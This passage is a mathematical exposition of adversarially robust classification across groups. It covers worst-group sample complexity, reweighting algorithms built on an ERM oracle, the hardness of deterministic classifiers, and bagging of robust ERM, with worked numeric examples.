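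The same contrast between 1/γ and 1/γ² appears in research on multi-group learning, again for ordinary losses. Tosh and Hsu's simple algorithm needs order 1/(γ²ε³) examples to come within ε of each group's best classifier, ignoring logarithms, while a more complicated one needs 1/(γε²). Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, bounds each group's excess error multiplied by the group's probability. An excess of ε on this scale can be ε/γ inside a group, so the general algorithm needs order 1/(γ²ε²) examples to guarantee an excess of at most ε within every group. If no input belongs to more than a fixed number of groups, and the learner can list them, a second algorithm needs only 1/(γε²), the number ERM usually needs for a single group with share γ. Disjoint groups satisfy the first condition, since each input belongs to just one.

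All these results depend on the number of groups, g, only through a logarithm. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a factor of √(ln g) in the margin is unavoidable in general. Its effect is small in practice: going from 20 groups to 2,000, with the smallest group still at 1,200 examples, raises our margin from 0.050 to 0.066.

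For the reverse direction, we can apply the earlier uniform convergence bound inside each group. If U(x) has at most k elements, then with probability at least 1 − δ

OPT_max,D ≤ OPT_max,S + √(2d · ln(enk/d)/n) + √(ln(g/δ)/(2n)),

provided that n ≥ d. With d = 10, k = 100, 20 groups and 1,000 examples in the smallest, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.51. For the average over the whole population, a sample of 1,000 gave 0.495. The worst-group optimum thus needs roughly as many examples in its smallest group as the ordinary optimum needs in total. A margin of 0.1 takes about 33,500 examples in that group, and if the group's share is 1%, the whole sample must have about 3.4 million.

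This requirement assumes that the groups appear in the sample at their natural rates. If the learner can decide how many examples to collect from each group, the groups' shares of the population no longer matter. Rittler and Chaudhuri give a requirement of log|H|/(γε²) for passively collected data and d/ε² + g/ε² for a learner that chooses, ignoring logarithmic factors. In our calculation for the published direction, collecting 1,200 examples from each of 20 groups takes 24,000 in total. If the rarest group makes up 0.1% of the population, natural sampling would take 1.2 million. Zhou and Bassily report a matching rate for convex losses. With K examples spread over p groups, the best achievable excess is of order √(p/K), which depends only on the number of examples per group.

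### Very small groups

The robust error of a group with five examples in the sample can only be a multiple of 20%. If the group's true error is 10%, its sample error is at least 20% in 41% of samples. A group with the same true error but only one example has a sample error of 100% in one sample out of ten, which makes the classifier's worst-group error on that sample 100%, however many examples the other groups have. *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, a 2022 paper on measures of the disparity between groups, finds the same kind of upward bias and mentions data in which many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person. The paper also warns against relying on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing one. Its intervals often miss the true disparity because they surround a biased estimate. Dropping the small groups removes the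 noise, but it also excludes from the analysis people who may already be marginalized.

Small groups can just as easily make OPT_max,S too low. Suppose that 1% of the population belongs to a rare group whose labels are fair coin tosses, and that H contains two classifiers. Both have zero robust error on everyone else. In the rare group, one always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1, whatever the adversary does, so OPT_max,D is 0.5. If a sample of 1,000 has ten examples from the rare group, the learner can pick whichever label is more common among those ten, and the sample optimum averages 0.377, as in the two-point problem. Adding a million more examples from the majority would not change this figure. The ordinary optimum barely changes between population and sample, since OPT_D is 0.005 and OPT_S averages 0.0038. The worst-group optimum is off by 0.123 on average, exactly 1/γ = 100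 times as much.

A group may also be missing from the sample. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 examples contains none of its members. If we take the maximum over the remaining groups, OPT_max,S can be 0 while every classifier in H fails on the entire missing group. The bounds above don't rule out this case, because they all require the smallest group to have at least one example.

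## How can a learner get close to the worst-group optimum?

Minimizing the worst group's robust error over H directly is often too hard to compute, because it involves two nested maxima, one over alterations and one over groups. Ordinary ERM is usually easier, but on a sample enlarged with altered copies it can return a classifier far less robust than the best one in H, as we saw. Ahmadi and colleagues instead call ERM many times with changing weights. They treat it as an *oracle*, a routine that returns the best classifier in H for any weighted sample, regardless of how it works inside.

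### One group

With a single group, the target is a low average robust error. Ahmadi and colleagues use the algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015. Every altered copy z of every training example has a weight, which starts at 1. Each round has three steps:

1. For each example, divide the weights of its copies by their sum, so that the copies have shares adding up to 1.
2. Call ERM on all the copies with these shares. Let h_t be the classifier it returns.
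3. Multiply the weight of every copy that h_t mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a fixed step size.

After T rounds, the output is the majority vote of h₁, …, h_T.

We can think of this as a repeated game. In each round, the adversary spreads one unit of weight over each example's copies, and the learner chooses the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The weights start out equal, so a classifier that mislabels one of an example's k copies has a weighted error of only 1/k on that example, although its robust loss is 1. If the learner's classifiers keep mislabeling that copy, the adversary moves its weight towards 1, and the weighted error from mislabeling it approaches the robust loss.

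Take four images with four altered copies each, and let H contain the thresholds "label 1 from a upwards" on a score computed from the image:

| Image | Label | Scores of the four copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B, C and D | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 each |

The threshold a = 0.5 mislabels one copy each of B, C and D, so its robust error is 3/4. The threshold a = 0 mislabels only the copies of A, and its robust error is 1/4, which is OPT_S. Let η = 1, so that weights double.

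In round 1, every copy has a share of 1/4. The threshold 0.5 has a weighted error of 3 · 1/4 = 0.75 and the threshold 0 has a weighted error of 4 · 1/4 = 1, so ERM returns 0.5, the less robust of the two. The copies of B, C and D with score 0 then double in weight, so each one's share rises to 2/5.

In round 2, the ERM objective is 3 · 2/5 = 1.2 at the threshold 0.5 and still 1 at the threshold 0, so ERM returns 0. All four copies of A double together, so their shares stay at 1/4. The objective is therefore the same in every later round, and ERM keeps returning 0. From round 3 on, the threshold 0 has the majority, and the vote attains OPT_S.

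### Why the weights work

For example i, let F_t be the total share of the copies that h_t mislabels, and let M be the number of rounds in which its most damaging copy causes a mistake. The sum of the example's weights starts at k and grows by a factor of 1 + ηF_t per round, so it ends at no more than k · exp(η · ΣF_t). It also ends at no less than (1 + η)^M, the final weight of the most damaging copy alone. Taking logarithms gives

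M · ln(1 + η) ≤ ln k + η · ΣF_t.

Since ln(1 + η) ≥ η − η²/2 and M ≤ T, it follows that

M/T ≤ (1/T) · ΣF_t + ln k/(ηT) + η/2.

The choice η = √(2 ln k/T) makes the last two terms add up to √(2 ln k/T).

Now average over the examples. In each round, the average of F_t is the weighted error of h_t. This is at most OPT_S, because the classifier that attains OPT_S pays no more on any example than its robust loss there, and ERM does at least as well. On the left, M/T is the share of the classifiers that mislabel the most damaging copy. This is the expected loss of a random choice among h₁, …, h_T when the adversary picks z before the draw. So

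sample robust error of the random choice ≤ OPT_S + √(2 ln k/T).

With T = 32 ln k/ε² rounds, the last term is ε/4. Ahmadi and colleagues state this term as 2√(ln k/T), which would take twice as many rounds to reach ε/4. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with k. For ε = 0.1, it is about 14,700 when k = 100 and about 20,800 for the 666 masked copies per image in PatchCleanser.

The majority vote at most doubles this error, as we saw, so its sample robust error is at most 2 · OPT_S + ε/2. From this, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that its population robust error is at most

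2 · OPT_D + ε

with high probability, given of the order of d(ln k)²/ε⁴ examples.

The vote's robust error can come close to twice OPT_S, so the factor 2 is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there are three examples, each with one easy copy that every classifier labels correctly and one hard copy. H contains three classifiers, and each gets a different hard copy right and the other two wrong, so OPT_S = 2/3. ERM picks the classifier whose mistakes have the lowest total weight, so it rotates among the three. Over three rounds, every hard copy receives two wrong votes out of three. The vote then fails on all three examples, although each classifier alone gets one right. With 101 such examples, and a classifier in H for every way of mislabelling exactly 51 of the hard copies, the vote's robust error is 1.98 times OPT_S.

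### A second loop for the groups

Nothing so far stops the errors from piling up in one group. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore put a second loop around the algorithm. Each group has a weight, at first 1/g, which its examples share equally. The inner algorithm runs with these weights and returns a vote h_t. The outer loop then multiplies the weight of group j by

1 − s · (1 − R_S(h_t | G_j)),

with a step size s, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups on which h_t does well lose weight to groups on which it does badly. If groups overlap, an example's weight is the sum of what it gets from each of its groups.

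Suppose that H contains just two classifiers, with these robust errors on the sample:

| | Daylight | Night |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 5% | 45% |
| h₂ | 35% | 25% |

h₂ attains OPT_max,S, which is 35%. Let s = 0.1, and let the inner algorithm return the better classifier for the current weights. With equal weights, h₁ has an average error of 25% and h₂ one of 30%, so the first round returns h₁. The daylight weight is then multiplied by 0.905 and the night weight by 0.945, which raises the night group's share of the total weight from 50% to 51.1%. After ten rounds, this share passes 60%, and h₂ becomes the better choice. From then on, the share stays near 60%, and the loop returns h₁ about once in five rounds. Choosing h₁ with probability 1/5 and h₂ with probability 4/5 gives an error of 29% in both groups.

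That is below OPT_max,S, which is a benchmark for single classifiers. A mixture can have a lower error by spreading the errors more evenly. The majority vote here is the same as h₂, with an error of 35%.

Ahmadi and colleagues state that when the outer loop runs for 9 ln g/ε² rounds and the inner loop for 36 ln k/ε² rounds, a random choice among the votes h₁, …, h_T has an expected robust error of at most OPT_max,S + ε in every group. They also state that the majority vote over h₁, …, h_T has a robust error of at most 2 · (OPT_max,S + ε) in every group.

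But the published proof has a gap. Each h_t is a majority vote, but the proof bounds its robust error as if it were a random choice and so omits the factor 2. The three hard copies are a counterexample to the guarantee for the random choice. If all three examples form one group, OPT_max,S is 2/3, while every outer round returns a vote with a robust error of 1.

A small change, which isn't in the paper, repairs both guarantees. The learner keeps all the classifiers that ERM returned instead of the votes, and measures a group's error by the average of M/T over its examples. The inequality from the one-group case then bounds the weighted average of these errors over the groups by OPT_max,S + ε/3, and the outer loop adds at most 2ε/3 for the worst group. Finally, the learner pools the classifiers from all outer rounds. The adversary must pick one z against the whole pool, which can't do more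 damage than picking a new z for each round. A classifier drawn at random from the pool therefore has an expected robust error of at most OPT_max,S + ε in every group, as long as the adversary picks z before the draw. The vote of the pool has a robust error of at most twice that.

For 20 groups, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the two loops make about 45 million calls to ERM. All of these calls are needed to build the pool of classifiers, but we don't have to keep the whole pool. With a million training examples, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 1,100 classifiers drawn at random from the pool are enough to keep the share of wrong votes within 0.1 of the full pool's at every altered copy. Ahmadi and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept and don't recommend it for neural networks, which may have too much capacity to benefit from this kind of reweighting.

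The learner doesn't use group membership at test time, so an attacker gains nothing by making an input look like it belongs to another group.

### From the sample to the population

For a group with a share p of the population, the published guarantee for the random choice is

robust error in the group ≤ (1 + ε/p) · (OPT_max,S + ε) + ε/p.

For the vote, OPT_max,S + ε is doubled. The random choice takes of the order of d(ln k)²/ε⁴ examples and the vote d · ln g · (ln k)²/ε⁶, because a vote over votes belongs to a much larger class. For a group with a share of 5%, OPT_max,S = 10%, d = 10, k = 100 and 20 groups, ignoring constants and further logarithms:

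| ε | Limit, random choice | Limit, vote | Examples, random choice | Examples, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 46% | 2 · 10¹⁰ | 6 · 10¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 12% | 23% | 2 · 10¹⁴ | 6 · 10²⁰ |

The earlier bound between the two worst-group optima turns these into guarantees relative to OPT_max,D, at the cost of another term of about ε/γ.

Two changes reduce the number of examples required. Thinning the pool at random, as above, lowers it to the order of d/ε⁴ for both outputs, ignoring logarithms. And if we apply uniform convergence inside each group, as we did for the optima, we no longer divide ε by the group's share. We then need on the order of d/ε⁴ examples from the smallest group, still much more than the d/ε² that ordinary learning takes.

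### Choosing which group to sample

With ordinary loss there is no attack, so any extra examples are needed because of the groups. Their number is known almost exactly, at least for a learner that can choose the group for each new example after seeing the previous ones. Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao introduced this setting in 2022 under the name *multi-distribution learning*. The benchmark is again the best common worst-group error, and the learner may output a random choice among classifiers in H.

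They proved that any learner needs of the order of (d + g)/ε² examples, and they came close to this with an algorithm that has an additional term of dg/ε. In 2023, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao replaced that term but paid d/ε⁴. Two papers then closed the gap in the same year. In *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023), Peng matched the lower bound up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of g/ε. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, matched it up to logarithms. For d = 100, g = 20 and ε = 0.1, the orders of magnitude are:

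| Method | Order of m | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learn each group to within ε separately | dg/ε² | 200,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + g)/ε² + dg/ε | 32,000 |
| Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao | d/ε⁴ + g/ε² | 1 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + g)/ε² | 12,000 |

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of game. A group's weight rises with the current classifier's error on that group, and ERM finds the best classifier for the weighted mixture of groups. They need fewer examples because they collect more data from groups with higher weight. With n_j examples from each group j, whose weight is w_j, the estimate of the weighted error has variance at most Σ w_j²/n_j. If n_j = n · w_j, this bound is 1/n, the same as for n examples from a single distribution. A group with 1% of the weight therefore needs only 1% of the examples.

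But the weights change from round to round, and drawing fresh examples every time would bring the total back to d/ε⁴. Zhang and colleagues reuse old examples and draw more from a group only when its weight reaches a new high. The total is then proportional to the sum of the groups' highest weights, which could in principle be as large as g. They prove that this sum grows only logarithmically. For instance, raising a group's weight from an eighth to a quarter takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and the whole algorithm runs for about that many rounds, so few groups ever get a large weight.

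Peng's algorithm takes exponential time even with an ERM oracle. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs only polynomially many oracle calls, but its constants are so large that, for the case in the table, it would draw nearly seven trillion examples in its first round.

### One classifier instead of a random choice

Many applications need a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for some problems, a learner that must output a single member of H needs at least dg/(240,000 · ε²) examples. Up to a constant factor, this is as many as it would need to learn every group separately.

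*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that drawing one classifier from the mixture and keeping it can give a much larger worst-group error than the mixture has. Suppose each of g groups contains a single input, and there are g classifiers, the i-th of which is wrong only in group i. Choosing a classifier at random for each prediction gives an error of 1/g in every group, but any single classifier has an error of 1 in one group. The majority vote makes no errors here if g is at least 3, but in general it can double the mixture's error.

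For arbitrary distributions, Larsen and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can output an efficient deterministic classifier within ε of the optimum, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. Their proof uses n inputs and n subsets of them. Each subset defines two groups, one with its inputs labelled 1 and one with the same inputs labelled 0. Tossing a coin for each prediction gives an error of 1/2 in every group. A deterministic classifier achieves this only if it outputs 1 on exactly half of every subset. It is NP-hard to tell whether such a labelling exists or whether every labelling is far from balanced on some subset. The problem is just as hard if the learner knows all the distributions, so more data doesn't help. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) still cites this result for the general case.

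The construction gives the same input different labels in different groups. If each input's label follows the same distribution in every group and the set of possible inputs is finite, Larsen and colleagues can turn the random choice into a fixed classifier using about g/ε² extra examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For each input, they draw a classifier once and keep its answer. The effects of these random draws average out over many inputs, but not for inputs that occur very often, so the algorithm first uses extra examples to find those inputs and handles them separately.

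### Competing with the best classifier for each group

In the example with daylight and night, the best common worst-group error was 35%. The best error for each group separately is 5% in daylight and 25% at night, and a learner that can tell the two apart achieves both by switching between h₁ and h₂. In 2021, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona used these separate optima as their benchmark for learning with ordinary loss. Switching by group may not be enough when groups overlap, because a photograph may show a motorway at night, and the best classifiers for "motorway" and "night" may label it differently.

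Tosh and Hsu's simple algorithm builds a list of rules of the form "if the input is in this group, use this classifier", and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. As long as some classifier's error on some group is more than ε below the current list's, the learner adds a rule for that group and classifier to the front of the list. If every group has a share of at least γ, each new rule lowers the overall error by at least γε, so the list stops growing after at most 1/(γε) rules. Lists of that length form a larger class than H, which is why the algorithm has the slow rate of 1/(γ²ε³).

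In October 2026, Okoroafor reached the optimal rate with an ERM oracle. If the groups and classifiers have VC dimensions d_G and d_H, his algorithm needs on the order of (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where ε bounds each group's excess error multiplied by the group's share. He proves a matching lower bound that holds even for learners with unlimited computing time. The algorithm processes the examples one by one, each time drawing many pairs of a group and a classifier and favouring pairs that would have beaten its past predictions. It then picks a random pair from those whose group contains the input, and outputs that classifier's label. On average, this prediction has exactly the same loss as the drawn pairs.

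The oracle has to optimize over groups and classifiers jointly. Okoroafor shows that separate ERM routines for the two cannot replace it in general, because the joint problem can encode Max-Cut, the NP-hard task of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The problem is easier when no input belongs to more than r groups. The shares of all groups then add up to at most r, so at most r/ε groups have a share of ε or more, and smaller ones can't contribute more than ε to the bound. If the learner can also list the groups of any input, it can train one classifier per large group with at most 2r/ε ordinary ERM calls and then combine them. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of r.

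### What carries over to robust loss

The rate of Zhang and colleagues should carry over to robust loss. They don't discuss attacks, but they allow any loss that depends on the classifier and the example. The VC dimension of the robust loss class, v, replaces d, and the oracle has to perform robust ERM. The number of examples is then of order (v + g)/ε². We had v ≤ 116 for d = 10 and k = 100, so with 20 groups and ε = 0.1 the order is 13,600 examples, compared with millions for the thinned pool. The guarantee is also stronger, because it holds even if the adversary sees the random draw before choosing z. None of these papers shows how to reach this rate with ordinary ERM alone.

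The barrier for single members of H doesn't transfer automatically, because Zhang and colleagues choose the loss function as part of their construction. The hardness result of Larsen and colleagues does transfer, and an attack even makes it apply more widely. Give every group its own separate inputs, and let the adversary replace each of them with one of n shared inputs. The groups are now disjoint and the labels consistent, but at the shared inputs the classifier faces the same contradictory demands as before. So unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms, no efficient learner can always find an efficient deterministic classifier whose worst-group robust error is within ε of OPT_max,D. (This extension isn't in their paper.)

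Their method for label-consistent groups also fails under attack. Suppose 10% of the classifiers in a mixture are wrong at each of the 13 rotations of a photograph. A randomly drawn classifier has an expected loss of 10% if the adversary picks the rotation before the draw. If we instead draw a classifier separately for each rotation and fix its answer, the probability that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹³, about 75%. The majority vote would be right on all 13 rotations.

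The separate benchmark of multi-group learning can be unattainable, as it was in the two-point problem. A list of rules doesn't help there, because it can't be used to determine which group an altered input came from. The learner would have to get the group from a source that the adversary can't alter, such as a car's clock if the groups are day and night. Okoroafor's algorithms also don't cover robust loss, because their analysis requires a loss that depends only on the label predicted at x.

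All the sample sizes for robust loss in this section also assume that v is finite, which need not be true for infinite perturbation sets. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri give learners whose sample size depends on d instead, but only for a single group, not for the worst of several. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner covers the agnostic setting.

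## Can one still learn when robust error on the sample is misleading?

Every sample size we derived for robust ERM depends on v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class. If v is much larger than the sample, a classifier can have no robust errors on the sample and many in the population. As we saw, v can be as large as we like even when d is at most 1. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs classes of this kind and shows that every proper learner can fail on them.

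### Private points

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 300, all with label 1, and let the adversary shift them by up to 0.2. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, H contains one classifier that outputs 0 at one point in the perturbation set of each chosen input and 1 everywhere else. None of these 100 points is a whole number, and they are private, meaning that no other classifier in H outputs 0 at any of them. H has about 4 · 10⁸¹ members, but their private points can all be different because each perturbation set is an interval containing infinitely many real numbers.

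H can't shatter two points, so d = 1. If a classifier outputs 0 at both points, both are its private points, and every other classifier outputs 1 at both. No classifier then gives the two points different labels.

The robust losses are far richer. Each classifier has robust loss 1 on its 100 chosen inputs and 0 on the other 200. Take any 100 inputs and any subset of them. Some classifier errs on exactly that subset, because the rest of its 100 errors can fall on the other 200 inputs. H therefore produces all 2^100 patterns of robust loss on these inputs, and v = 100. With 3m inputs and m errors per classifier, v = m while d is still 1. (This is consistent with the bound of order d log k for finite perturbation sets, since each U(x) here contains more than 10⁸¹ private points.)

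Now let D be uniform on the 300 examples. Every classifier in H has a population robust error of exactly 1/3, so OPT_D = 1/3. But a sample of 100 examples contains at most 100 different inputs, and H contains a classifier whose robust errors all fall on inputs outside the sample, so OPT_S = 0 on every sample of this size. OPT_S stays at 0 until the sample contains more than 200 different inputs, which takes about 330 draws on average. Ordinary test error doesn't reveal the problem either, because every classifier in H labels all 300 unaltered inputs correctly.

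Robust ERM does as well here as any method that picks from H, since all classifiers in H are equally good in the population. But the rule that always outputs 1, which isn't in H, does better, with no robust errors.

### Why every proper learner can fail

The second version keeps the same H, but D is uniform on only 200 of the 300 inputs, and the learner does not know which. One classifier in H errs only on the 100 inputs that never occur, so OPT_D = 0 and the problem is realizable.

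A sample of 100 examples now contains about 79 different inputs on average. A proper learner has to output a classifier that errs on exactly 100 inputs. It can avoid errors on the 79 in the sample, but then all 100 errors fall among the other 221 inputs, of which 121 occur in the population. Since all labels are 1, the sample gives no way to distinguish these 121 from the 100 that never occur. Averaged over all choices of which 200 inputs occur, about 55 of the 100 errors fall on inputs that occur, which gives a population robust error of about 27%.

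| | D uniform on all 300 inputs | D uniform on a hidden 200 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT_D | 1/3 | 0 |
| OPT_S with 100 examples | 0 | 0 |
| Train-test gap of robust ERM | 1/3 | about 0.27 |
| Excess robust error of robust ERM | 0 | about 0.27 |
| Robust error of "always 1" | 0 | 0 |

The two columns look almost the same if one compares only training and test error, but the gap between these errors is entirely the difference of optima in the first column and entirely excess robust error in the second.

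Montasser and colleagues prove that with 3m inputs and m examples, every proper learner has an average robust error of at least 1/4. So for some choice of the 2m inputs, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For any one value of m, a larger sample would solve the problem, because the learner would eventually see every input that occurs. To rule this out, they combine copies of the construction, one for every m, each with its own inputs. The classifiers in each copy output 0 on the inputs of all the other copies. The combined class still has d ≤ 1, but no finite sample size is enough for a proper learner. They also conclude that with finite perturbation sets, a proper learner sometimes needs a sample that grows with log k, whatever d is.

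An improper learner can avoid this problem by taking a majority vote. In the class on 300 inputs, no two classifiers output 0 at the same point. The majority vote of any three different classifiers therefore outputs 1 everywhere, and its robust error is zero.

### Two earlier remedies

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any U, some improper learner succeeds whenever d is finite. Their learner runs robust ERM on small subsets of the sample, each containing on the order of d examples. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the altered inputs that the chosen classifiers get wrong, until their majority vote is right on every alteration of every training example.

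Zero robust error on the sample isn't enough, as we have just seen. The guarantee comes from *sample compression*. Suppose we can reconstruct the final vote from only c of the m training examples. The other m − c examples then act as a fresh test set, and there are at most m^c ways to choose the c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population robust error is therefore at most

(c ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − c).

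For c = 100, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is 9.3%.

How small c can be depends on the *dual VC dimension* of H, written d\*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. It is the largest number of classifiers in H such that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some input gets the label 1 from every classifier in the first group and 0 from every classifier in the second. For upward thresholds d\* = 1, because if a is below b, no input can get 1 from the threshold at b and 0 from the threshold at a. For linear classifiers d\* = d, but in general d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

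For the 2019 learner, c is on the order of d · d\*, so the sample size is on the order of d · d\*/ε, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10, d\* can be 2,047, so the learner can need about 2,000 times as many examples as ordinary learning. Its computation is even less practical, since it makes on the order of m^d calls to robust ERM, or about 10³⁰ calls for d = 10 and a thousand examples.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, then constructed a learner that is close to the best possible for each particular H and U in the realizable setting. With 2m − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust error is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with m. The learner uses a graph whose vertices are all the data sets of m examples that some classifier in H labels without robust error. An edge joins two data sets that differ in a single example if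 the two differing examples have different labels and overlapping perturbation sets. For an altered input that lies in both perturbation sets, the learner must choose between the two labels, and it makes these choices to keep the number of robust mistakes low.

Tailoring the learner to U can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers can have zero robust error, so one example is enough in the realizable setting, even if H contains all classifiers and d is infinite. The 2022 paper also gives a problem that no *local* learner can solve, meaning one that knows the perturbation sets of the training examples but not of other inputs. For each number n there is an input with label 1, another with label 0, and a third input between them. The adversary can move one of the first two to the third, and only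 U determines which. A local learner has to guess which one for every n missing from its sample, while a learner that knows all of U needs no examples. H again has infinite VC dimension.

The paper also uses its graph to define a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable for the given U. The paper conjectures that this dimension is at most a constant times d, which would mean that the exponential sample size from 2019 was far larger than necessary.

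### Voting among robust ERMs

In 2026, two preprints used local learners to remove the exponential factor. Both use *bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. In bagging, a learner trains many classifiers on random parts of the same sample and takes their majority vote.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, which Montasser posted in August, draws examples with replacement from an initial stretch of the sample, runs robust ERM on them, and repeats this with fresh draws. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri posted a variant called *binomial bagging*, which keeps each example with probability 1/2. They report that they found their results independently. Both papers prove that in the realizable setting, for every perturbation map U,

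m of the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough. Ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x} and needs just as many, so no bound that holds for all U can be better by more than a constant factor. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the order falls from as much as two million examples to 1,000. The result also proves the conjecture of 2022 about the dimension.

Hanneke and Shaeiri say that their main technical ideas came from an exchange with two large language models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Their proof for the realizable setting is short enough to check by hand.

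### At most 60d mistakes

For each of the 2^m subsets A of the m training examples, let h_A be the classifier that robust ERM returns on A. The binomial-bagging vote is the majority vote of all these classifiers. If some classifier in H has no robust errors on the sample, then h_A has no robust errors on the examples in A.

We test the vote by leaving out one example at a time. Example i is *hard* if the vote trained on the other m − 1 examples makes a robust error on it, and q is the number of hard examples. For each hard example, we fix one altered input zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which that vote is wrong. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d by counting the same errors in two ways.

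1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong at zᵢ.
2. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q fixed points. It is never wrong at more than q of them, so at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce q/5 or more errors. (If fewer did, the average would be below 1/16 · q + 15/16 · q/5 = q/4.)
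3. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, H produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on the q points, if q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 2^m/(16 · (eq/d)^d) subsets.
4. Every subset that produces this pattern must omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error, because h_A is right on all alterations of the examples it has seen. Only 2^(m − q/5) subsets, at most, omit that many given examples.

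Comparing the last two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

As in the bound on v for finite perturbation sets, the left side eventually outgrows the right, which limits q. For d = 1, the left side is 4,096 at q = 60 and the right side is about 2,610, and the inequality also fails for every larger q. In general, it fails whenever q ≥ 60d. For d = 10, this gives q < 600, while solving the inequality numerically gives the tighter bound q ≤ 348.

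If we draw m + 1 examples from D and leave one out at random, that example is a fresh test for a vote trained on the other m. The expected population robust error of the vote is therefore at most 60d/(m + 1). For the class with 300 inputs and 100 examples, this bound is 59%, which is too weak to be useful. But the bound falls as m grows, however large we make the construction. With 6,000 examples and d = 1 it is 1%, while every proper learner still has an average robust error of at least 25% on the corresponding class with 18,000 inputs.

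The proof does not depend on the number of alterations in U(x). A single robust ERM can fail on a new example at any point of U(x), and in the private-point class each classifier fails at a different one. But the vote fails only if half of the classifiers are wrong at the same point, so we can fix one point per hard example before counting. On q fixed points, H produces no more patterns than in ordinary learning. Montasser's proof uses the same idea in another form. For a random example, he takes the largest share of robust ERMs that are wrong at any one z in U(x), and shows that the average square of this share is at most of order d/m.

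Hanneke and Shaeiri turn the bound on expected error into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ by training a vote on the first t examples, for each t from m/4 to m − 1. The final classifier is the majority of these votes. Its robust error is at most twice their average robust error, by the argument we used for the vote of a random choice.

The output need not lie in H, but for some classes the learner can replace it with a member of H. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the *projection number* k_p, the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 with the following property. For any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k share of them disagree with it. A proper learner then needs of the order of

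(k_p · d · log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. In the private-point class, the majority of all classifiers outputs 1 everywhere, and only one classifier disagrees at any private point. No member of H outputs 1 everywhere, so k_p equals the number of classifiers, which has 82 digits.

### How many robust ERMs does the vote need?

Training 2^m classifiers is infeasible, but it is enough to draw N subsets at random and vote among their classifiers if, simultaneously for every input, the share of the N classifiers that output 1 is close to the share among all 2^m. This is uniform convergence again, with inputs and classifiers exchanged, so the required N depends on d\*. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* shows that N of the order of d\* + log(1/δ) is enough for the whole procedure. The N runs of robust ERM don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel,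 unlike the rounds of boosting.

For linear classifiers on 3,072 pixel values, d\* is 3,073, so the vote needs thousands of runs of robust ERM. For networks of simple threshold units, d\* is at most polynomial in d. In the worst case, d\* is exponential in d, and the exponential factor then applies to the number of runs instead of the number of examples.

Montasser proves that a learner with access to H only through robust ERM can need at least d\* calls to it. For every d and every sample size, he constructs a family of classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on at least one of these classes, even though the problem is realizable. With d = 10, a learner that makes 2,046 calls can fail no matter how much data it has.

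We can see the reason in the smallest case, d = 1 and d\* = 3. Suppose the learner has made two calls and received the classifiers f₁ and f₂. The construction ensures that somewhere outside the training data there are two inputs that H labels as follows:

| | f₁ | f₂ | All other classifiers in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second input | 0 | 1 | 0 |

H is so large that the classifier with zero robust error is almost certainly one of the others. The adversary substitutes the first input when the true label is 1 and the second when it is 0. Since f₁ and f₂ treat the two inputs identically, the learner can't tell which is which, so it is wrong half of the time whatever labels it gives them. In ordinary realizable learning, by contrast, a vote of three empirical risk minimizers (ERMs) achieves the optimal rate.

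The constants are also large. In Montasser's proof, just the step from the votes on initial stretches to their average multiplies the error bound by 7. So although the rate is settled, neither paper gives a realistic estimate of how much data to collect.

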